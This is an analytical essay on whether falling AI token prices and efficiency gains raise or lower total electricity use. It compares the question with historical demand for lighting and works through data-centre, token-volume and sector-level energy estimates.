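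Other buyers keep switching to better models. In Zhang and Zhang's revision, the price of a given capability on OpenRouter fell 71 per cent a year between February 2024 and October 2026, while the average price paid fell only 17 per cent. On average, then, buyers took most of the gain as better models. Even among open models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share to larger ones. The evidence that demand for capability saturates is mixed.

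The range of valuable uses also looks narrow so far. Programming rose from about 11 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. More than half of open-model use was roleplay, such as interactive fiction. Roleplay depends on a person's spare time, much as the use of evening light does. Programming depends less on people's time because tests can check much of the output without a person reading it.

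### The case that demand has no ceiling

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, argue that reasoning models remove the limits that restrained earlier computing. Between 2010 and 2018, data-centre computation grew by 550 per cent but electricity use grew by only about 6 per cent. They attribute the small rise in electricity use to better efficiency and to users' needs eventually levelling off. They argue that reasoning models give better answers whenever they get more computation, so developers will put any saving into deeper reasoning.

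Their argument depends on how quickly the benefit of extra tokens declines. They describe performance as improving with exponential investment, meaning that each equal gain takes several times as much computation as the last. Suppose the value of an answer is $V \ln x$, where $x$ is the number of tokens and $V$ is a constant. A buyer who pays $p$ per token gets the most net value from $x = V/p$ tokens. Spending per answer is then $V$ at any price, so the elasticity is 1. Token use doesn't saturate, but there is no backfire either if electricity per token falls in proportion to price.

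If answers cannot improve beyond a certain quality, the elasticity falls. Suppose the value of $x$ tokens is $V(1 - e^{-x/k})$, where $k$ sets how quickly quality approaches its ceiling. The best choice is $x = k\ln\!\big(V/(kp)\big)$, and the elasticity is $k/x$. It equals 1 when the buyer uses $k$ tokens and a third when the buyer uses $3k$. A simple factual question probably reaches its ceiling quickly. The results for model judges also suggest a ceiling, as do measurements cited in *The Harness Effect* that show quality declining as inputs get longer. Unsolved research problems may have no ceiling within any realistic budget, so the assumption of no ceiling is most plausible for the hardest work.

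Demand could also grow because agents take over work that people are paid to do. Companies could spend on tokens instead of wages even if customers want no more of the finished product, much as steam replaced water-wheels in Jevons's mills. Lighting offers little guidance here, since lamps mostly replaced other lamps. The limit would be the wage bill, which is large. Bain's analysts expect companies eventually to spend 30 per cent of their operating budgets on tokens and 70 per cent on staff. But companies already ration tokens. Rogelberg reports that Uber capped AI spending at $1,500 a month per employee, and an Nvidia executive said that computing for his team cost far more than its employees did.

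### A day of office work

The electricity an AI system would use to do one office worker's job for a day depends on how many tokens it needs. Agents differ so much that an estimate has to start from a range. One million tokens is close to what the median firm now buys per employee each day. Ten million equals 500 coding requests of 20,000 tokens each. Uber's cap would buy about 70 million a day at $1 per million, so 100 million is very heavy use.

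*Photons = Tokens* gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token and uses 0.0005 in its calculations. If every token used that much, a million would use 0.5 kilowatt-hours. A price of $1 per million tokens gives about the same figure if electricity makes up 3 or 4 per cent of the price and costs 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. But most of an agent's tokens are cached input. If electricity use follows Luna's price ratio, with 15 input tokens for every output token and 90 per cent of the input cached, a million tokens use closer to 0.05 kilowatt-hours. The last column assumes that AI does the work of 100 million people for 250 days a year.

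| Tokens for a day's work | Cost at $1 per million | Electricity per day (kWh) | Electricity per year for 100 million workers (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 | 0.05–0.5 | 1–13 |
| 10 million | $10 | 0.5–5 | 13–125 |
| 100 million | $100 | 5–50 | 125–1,250 |

If the day's work uses one million tokens, it could take as little electricity as a 10-watt LED uses in five hours. At 100 million tokens, the yearly total could exceed half of the 2,200 terawatt-hours that the world uses for lighting. The result depends far more on tokens per task than on the number of workers, which is a round figure that can be scaled up or down.

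The electricity used next year depends on how much electricity per token falls and how many tokens the task takes. If the task still takes 10 million tokens while electricity per token falls 2.5- to 4.2-fold, the day's work uses 60 to 76 per cent less electricity. If the developer also replaces one agent with a group and tokens rise 3.75-fold, electricity use would be between 11 per cent lower and 50 per cent higher. A tenfold rise in tokens would multiply electricity use by 2.4 to 4.

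### Which decade of lighting AI resembles

Spending on light in Britain rose from 0.5 per cent of income in 1800 to 2.3 per cent in 1850, and fell in the twentieth century as demand became inelastic. AI spending is still in the rising phase. According to Zhang and Zhang's revision, revenue grew about threefold a year at OpenAI and 4.5-fold at Anthropic, while the price of a given capability kept falling. This looks most like British lighting in the 1840s, when gas was replacing tallow and the estimated price elasticity was about 1.2.

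The resemblance to lighting in the 1840s is strongest for agents. Chatbot conversation may be closer to electric light in the 1950s, because many people get it free or for a flat fee and have only so many hours to read. The comparison with the 1840s is also weak evidence of elastic demand, since better models and new customers would raise spending even at constant prices. The market may not stay at its current stage for long, either. Light took from 1850 to 1900 to become ten times cheaper, and the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by more than that every year.

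If AI's share of company budgets fell and stayed lower while prices kept dropping, that would be a sign that the market had reached the stage lighting reached in the 1900s. A more direct test would hold the model and task fixed, cut the price, and count the tokens developers use for each result their customers accept. In Ramp's records, a rise in Sunday's share of business tokens from about 6 per cent towards a seventh, or 14 per cent, would be a sign of agents working without people.

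## Data-centre electricity and the part cheaper inference explains

If cheaper tokens raised energy use, part of the increase would appear in data centres' electricity use. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is 17 per cent more than in 2024 and a little over a fifth of what the world uses for lighting. The lighting elasticities offer one way to estimate how much of this growth comes from cheaper inference.

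### Totals and projections

The International Energy Agency has updated its outlook twice since its first large study of AI and energy in April 2025.

| Date of estimate | Recent electricity use | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 415 TWh (2024) | 945 TWh |
| April 2026 | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh |
| November 2026 | about 500 TWh | about 1,000 TWh |

The latest figures come from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as reported in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). They are from its Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

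The IEA's projection of data-centre electricity use in 2030 has hardly changed, although investment has soared. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026. It kept its forecast because shortages of chips, grid connections and power equipment make much faster growth before 2030 less likely (*Key questions on energy and AI*, 2026). The agency thinks electricity use could turn out higher after 2030, once investment eases the shortages.

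Electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, which means growth of about 25 per cent a year. Data centres as a whole added 70 TWh in 2025, which limits how much of the total the AI-focused ones could have used. If only the AI-focused centres had grown, they would have used 140 TWh in 2024 and 210 TWh in 2025. If the others had grown by 10 per cent, the AI-focused centres would have used about 107 TWh in 2025. They therefore probably used between 22 and 43 per cent of all data-centre electricity that year.

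Data centres in the United States used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023 and could use 325 to 580 TWh by 2028. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The range implies growth of 13 to 27 per cent a year. For AI servers alone, *Position* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the footprint of open models, cites estimates of 53 to 76 TWh in 2024 and 165 to 326 TWh in 2028.

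### How much of it is inference

Only part of the electricity in data centres goes to AI, and only part of that to inference. According to Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026) in *The environmental impact of ICT*, estimates of AI's share vary so much because AI is becoming harder to separate from other computing, few companies publish electricity figures for each kind of work, and researchers define AI differently.

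The split between training and inference is even less certain. Facebook researchers reported in 2022 that experiments used 10 per cent of the company's machine-learning power, training 20 per cent and inference 70 per cent. Those figures covered many applications, including models that recommend posts and advertisements. A company developing frontier models probably uses a larger share of its power for training and experiments.

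AI chips also run models other than chatbots and agents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. Recommendation systems, image generators and smaller companies' models use much of the rest.

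Token counts give an independent check. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites an estimate by the research publication Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 54,000 a day for every person on Earth. At the 0.05 to 0.5 kilowatt-hours per million tokens used above for a day of office work, a year of tokens at this rate would take 8 to 80 TWh.

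The AI chips sold by early 2026 need more than 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Running constantly, they would use about 88 TWh a year. Processing tokens could account for anything from a tenth to nine tenths of that electricity, so AI's total use is a poor measure of the energy used for inference.

### Why a rising total does not prove backfire

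The rise from 2024 to 2025 is not proof of backfire, because demand would have changed even without the efficiency gain.

Suppose that during 2025 the price of a given level of performance fell 13-fold and the electricity it needed fell 4.2-fold, both within the ranges estimated earlier, and that all the electricity in AI-focused centres went to inference. With the elasticity of 0.13 from German households, these two changes would have cut the centres' electricity use to a third of its old level. It actually rose by half, so other causes must have multiplied demand 4.5-fold. Without the cheaper, more efficient models, the centres would have used three times as much electricity as they did.

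With the British elasticity of 0.6, the same two changes would have raised electricity use by 11 per cent, and other causes would have raised it by a further 35 per cent. The observed 50 per cent growth is therefore consistent with either a large saving or a mild backfire.

The nearly flat electricity use of data centres from 2010 to 2018, which Wiesner and colleagues contrast with reasoning models, is just as ambiguous. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that data centres used about 205 TWh in 2018, although their computing had grown 6.5-fold since 2010. Electricity per unit of computing had fallen about sixfold, or 20 per cent a year. Servers and storage became more efficient, software let one server do the work of several, and companies moved from small server rooms to large centres that needed less electricity for cooling.

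This is the best counter-example to the idea that efficiency in computing always backfires, but it does not show that rebound was zero. If computing would have tripled without the efficiency gain, people used about 2.2 times as much as they otherwise would have, and rebound was 23 per cent even though total electricity use hardly changed. If computing would have grown 6.5-fold regardless, there was no rebound.

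Flat use ended at about the time Masanet's estimates stop. Rottenberg and colleagues report that growth accelerated to about 12 per cent a year from 2017, and attribute the acceleration to cloud computing, online media, social networks and AI. Growth at that rate from 205 TWh in 2018 would give about 405 TWh in 2024, close to the IEA's figure of 415 TWh.

Some of the earlier savings, such as those from moving servers out of badly cooled rooms, could happen only once. Cooling and other overheads accounted for only 8 per cent of the electricity in Google's figure for a text prompt, so little is left to save there. But the growth in AI's electricity use comes from faster growth in demand rather than slower efficiency gains. The electricity needed for a given level of AI performance has been falling 2.5- to 4.2-fold a year, compared with about 1.25-fold a year for a unit of computing between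 2010 and 2018. Computing grew by about 26 per cent a year in the earlier period, while the number of tokens has recently been growing about tenfold a year.

### When chips and power are sold out

The formula for rebound assumes that sellers can supply whatever buyers want at the new price. An electricity company could usually supply a household that left its lamps on longer, but a seller of tokens may have no spare chips and no room on its grid connection.

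A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours. If new software halves the electricity used per token, the centre can serve twice as many tokens. As long as buyers want the extra tokens, it still uses 876 gigawatt-hours. None of the expected saving occurs, so the rebound is 100 per cent, whatever the price elasticity.

Elasticity still determines how far the price must fall before customers buy the extra tokens. If nothing else changes, the price must fall by a factor of 3.2 to double sales at an elasticity of 0.6, and by a factor of 1.9 at 1.1. If enough new customers would buy at the old price, it need not fall at all.

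The AI industry appears to be close to this situation. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at busy times. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027.

Epoch AI's study of a possible compute crunch compared supply and demand in tokens. To estimate supply, the researchers assumed that every Nvidia Blackwell chip was running Kimi K2.6, a large open model. These chips make up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The researchers calculated how long the chips would take to read each request and write each answer, then corrected the result using 111 benchmark runs of a similar model. To estimate demand, they assumed that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use it as heavily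 as staff at Apple or Meta. Meta's 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each.

| Estimate | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Supply, requests of 8,000 input tokens | 20 billion |
| Supply, requests of 25,000 input tokens | 6 billion |
| Supply, requests of 128,000 input tokens | 0.5 billion |
| Possible demand from software engineers | 0.2–4 billion |

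The chips could comfortably serve short requests, but not heavy use of agents that reread long histories. Epoch AI also estimated that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, while demand was growing about tenfold. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is weak because they don't know which models process the tokens in the demand figures. Many of the extra tokens probably come from small models that need far less computing. If they didn't, the chips could have kept up only if a large share of them had been idle.

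Capacity for agents has since grown faster than that estimate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that agent capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. If computation per joule improved by 40 per cent, the long-run rate for leading chips, the chips' power demand rose about 1.9-fold, and the same electricity could run about 2.5 times as much agent work as a year earlier, not counting any improvement in the models. But agent capacity still grew less than half as much as tokens.

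When supply is this tight, electricity use depends on how much capacity suppliers have built and connected. OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because the chips improved. The company used the gain in efficiency to do more computing with the power it could get.

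Rebound can still occur more slowly, through investment. If cheaper inference raises expected revenue, companies build more data centres, which add to electricity use when they open a year or more later. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. At 12 gigawatts, its centres would use 105 TWh a year if they ran constantly at full power. Gas lighting's rebound was similarly delayed while companies installed pipes and coin meters.

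Construction depends not only on token prices but also on investors' expectations, general financing conditions, local opposition and delays in connecting to the grid, according to the IEA. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1 per cent of world output, and doubts that spending can keep growing at its recent pace unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Falling token prices could coincide with a building boom without causing much of it.

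The shortage probably affects large models much more than small ones. Epoch AI predicted in May that the price of large models would rise while ordinary users moved to smaller ones, and OpenAI's price cut for its small Luna model fits that prediction. Sellers may have enough capacity for small models that the ordinary formula applies to them.

### Lighting elasticities applied to tokens

The table applies the formula to one year of price falls at two rates from the earlier estimates, 5-fold and 13-fold. Electricity for a given level of performance falls 2.5- to 4.2-fold. The last two columns give the electricity used afterwards as a percentage of the starting level, assuming nothing else changes.

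| Source of the elasticity | Elasticity | Growth in use, 5-fold price fall | Growth in use, 13-fold price fall | Electricity, 5-fold price fall | Electricity, 13-fold price fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German households, 2010–12 | 0.13 | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 29–49 | 33–56 |
| Britain, 2000s | 0.6 | 2.6-fold | 4.7-fold | 63–105 | 111–186 |
| Sellers of the same AI model, 2025 | 1.1 | 5.9-fold | 17-fold | 140–235 | 400–672 |
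| Britain, 1860s | 1.7 | 15-fold | 78-fold | 367–617 | 1,860–3,130 |

The prediction from lighting depends on which elasticity is used. A household elasticity implies a large energy saving, while a Victorian one implies a 3.7- to 31-fold rise in energy use in a single year. The modern British elasticity implies a saving in some cases and a rise in others. The estimate of 1.1 for tokens implies backfire throughout, but the elasticity for the whole market should be lower.

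Growth in token use rules out some of these rows. Google processes about 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and Epoch AI reports that this has grown about tenfold in a year. Exponential View's estimate for all providers has grown at a similar rate. The next table divides this tenfold growth by the growth that each elasticity predicts from price, which leaves the growth that new users, better models and other causes must explain. The first column of results uses the 1.7-fold yearly fall in price that Zhu measured across all models on sale.

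| Elasticity | Left to explain, 1.7-fold price fall | Left to explain, 5-fold price fall | Left to explain, 13-fold price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 9.3-fold | 8.1-fold | 7.2-fold |
| 0.6 | 7.3-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 1.1 | 5.6-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.6-fold |
| 1.7 | 4.1-fold | 0.6-fold | 0.1-fold |

A figure below 1 means that the price fall alone would have produced more growth than occurred. The Victorian elasticity gives a figure below 1 for both of the faster price falls, so demand for tokens cannot be that elastic unless most buyers saw much smaller price cuts or sellers ran out of capacity. An elasticity of 1.1 also gives a figure below 1 for a 13-fold price fall.

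Causes other than falling prices explain much of the growth. According to the IEA, major AI companies reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times as much revenue. Tokens per request on OpenRouter grew about twofold a year. If the growth in users and in tokens per request applied to the whole market and had nothing to do with price, together they would account for sixfold growth. Falling prices would then have to account for only the remaining 1.7-fold, which needs an elasticity of 0.20 if prices fell 13-fold and 0.32 if they fell 5-fold. Both are below the lowest break-even figures for those price falls, 0.36 and 0.57, so cheaper and more efficient inference would have saved electricity.

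But price probably did affect both trends. Companies can offer free chatbots to hundreds of millions of people partly because each answer costs so little, and developers add reasoning and longer documents when tokens are cheap. If price caused half of the sixfold growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, the elasticity would be 0.55 for a 13-fold fall and 0.87 for a 5-fold fall. Both are near the top of their break-even ranges, 0.36 to 0.56 and 0.57 to 0.89, so cheaper inference would probably have raised electricity use. The answer depends on why people started using AI and why their requests became longer, which can't be determined from token counts.

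The first case looks different under Zhu's price trend, which gives a 1.7-fold fall. Explaining the remaining 1.7-fold growth then requires an elasticity of about 1. That elasticity is above the break-even range of 0.4 to 0.9 if buyers' electricity savings shrank in proportion to their price savings. However, price would have caused only about a fifth of the growth in tokens on a logarithmic scale, and the extra electricity would be small.

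Electricity per token may also have fallen faster than 2.5- to 4.2-fold. If tokens grew tenfold while electricity use in AI-focused centres rose by half, and inference kept the same share of it, electricity per token fell 6.7-fold in a year. Part of that drop must come from a shift to small models and cached text rather than from better efficiency at a fixed level of performance. But combining the recent improvement in chips for agents with the earlier estimates for algorithms gives a yearly gain of 4.5- to 7.4-fold. The IEA estimates that energy per AI task is falling tenfold a year or more. This probably describes simple requests better than agents, which the agency says can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text.

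With an efficiency gain of 4.5- to 7.4-fold, the modern British elasticity of 0.6 implies that electricity use would end up between 65 per cent lower and 4 per cent higher. On those figures, cheaper inference explains a good part of the growth in tokens but almost none of the growth in electricity use. Electricity use must have grown for other reasons, including new users, more demanding tasks, training and the construction boom.

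The IEA estimates that simple AI text answers would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now, if they replaced every conventional web search in the world. Moving an existing task to AI adds little electricity use if the number of requests stays fairly stable. New uses such as video generation, reasoning and agents could add far more, but for these the effect of lower prices is hard to separate from the effect of better models.

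### Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford on rebound in AI

In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford argue that the debate over AI's environmental footprint concentrates too much on direct effects, such as the electricity and water that data centres use, and neglects the ways efficiency can increase consumption. They say better technology alone does not ensure a smaller footprint, because the outcome also depends on business incentives, government policy and social norms. They recommend studying AI's effects with social science as well as engineering.

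This claim is weaker than a claim of backfire, and the lighting record supports it. Better lamps saved energy, but the total used to light the world's buildings stayed about level.

Raza and colleagues describe the growth in data-centre electricity use as consistent with rebound, but state that "causal effects cannot yet be firmly established". They point to conditions that make rebound possible, including low energy use per request and rapid growth in the number of messages. Those conditions would exist in any fast-growing market, whether or not lower prices caused the growth.

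Raza and colleagues extend the argument to open models, which other developers can adapt. Each adapted version may need little computing, but there can be many of them, and nobody adds up their electricity use. Raza and colleagues estimate that versions of Meta's Llama 3 used 0.5 to 3 times as much computing as the original training, which took 7.7 million hours of chip time. Their inputs do not support this. They count 146 documented versions, each of which took between 1 and 500 hours. Even at 500 hours each, these would have used 73,000 hours, less than 1 per cent of the original. The low end of the estimate would require at least 7,700 versions at 500 hours each. There may be enough undocumented versions to reach that total, but nobody has counted them.

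Their proposal for standard reporting of electricity use does not depend on this estimate. A public record of tokens and electricity use for each large service would also supply much of the evidence missing from the calculations above. It would not show how much use there would have been at the old price. Estimating that still requires a randomised discount or something like it.

In the 2014 argument over LEDs, economists replied that extra use has value and that emissions need a carbon price. That reply also applies to AI, but it depends on governments charging for the emissions, so Luccioni and colleagues' concern about incentives remains relevant.

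### Energy use outside data centres

Cheaper inference could also change how much energy factories, offices and vehicles use. He and colleagues estimated this for the United States by matching the tasks AI could do in each occupation with the energy that different sectors use. For each sector, they calculated the change in energy use as

$$\Delta E = \alpha E\left[(1-\eta)(1+\varepsilon) - 1\right]$$

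where $E$ is the energy used in work exposed to AI, $\alpha$ is the share of that work that adopts it, $\eta$ is the energy saved per unit of output and $\varepsilon$ is the resulting rise in output. This is the same comparison as $f^e/g$, with $1+\varepsilon$ in place of $f^e$ and $1-\eta$ in place of $1/g$. If AI saves 20 per cent of the energy per unit, total use rises when output grows by more than 25 per cent.

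The table gives their central estimates for full adoption, converted to terawatt-hours of all fuels.

| Sector | Energy exposed to AI (TWh) | Net change (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 1,230 | −64 |
| Industry | 1,320 | +370 |
| Commercial transport and freight | 1,000 | +330 |
| Total | 3,550 | +630 |

He and colleagues describe the increase as several times the electricity US data centres now use. They found a net rise in industry and in transport in more than 99 per cent of 10,000 simulations, and a saving in commercial buildings in 88 per cent.

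Those percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. No one has measured rebound from AI in these sectors, so He and colleagues borrowed values from studies of other technologies, including ride-hailing and self-driving cars. They multiplied these values by a factor for how strongly each sector responds to lower costs. A sector's energy use rises if its factor exceeds about 0.8. They assumed 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings and 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport, so these choices largely determined which sectors would save energy. A stricter method of converting published rebound rates into extra output halved the total increase to about 320 TWh.

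The comparison with data centres is also between the increase at full adoption, at no particular date, and their electricity use in 2023. At a quarter of full adoption, the increase would be about 160 TWh, slightly less than data centres used in 2023 and well below the 325 to 580 TWh they could use by 2028. The comparison treats a unit of electricity as equal to a unit of petrol or gas, ignoring the energy that power stations lose as heat. The study gives stronger evidence that effects outside data centres could be large than that they will raise energy use.

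Token prices probably have little influence on many of these effects. A freight company that uses AI to plan its routes pays for software, staff and lorries as well as tokens, so even free tokens would hardly change the cost of moving a tonne of goods. Models good enough to drive the lorries could cut that cost much more.

The IEA estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent. Energy demand would rise less than output because the growth would occur mainly in services and in rich countries, where extra output needs relatively little energy. The increase could still exceed the energy that data centres use directly, which is projected to be 950 TWh in 2030, less than 1 per cent of the world's final energy consumption.

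The agency also estimates that known uses of AI, such as running industrial processes more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3 per cent of final energy consumption, if companies overcome the obstacles to adopting them. That would cancel most or all of the increase in energy demand from growth caused by AI, but many energy companies still lack the staff and data to achieve it. In the IEA's analysis, energy policies and technologies affect total demand far more than this growth does.
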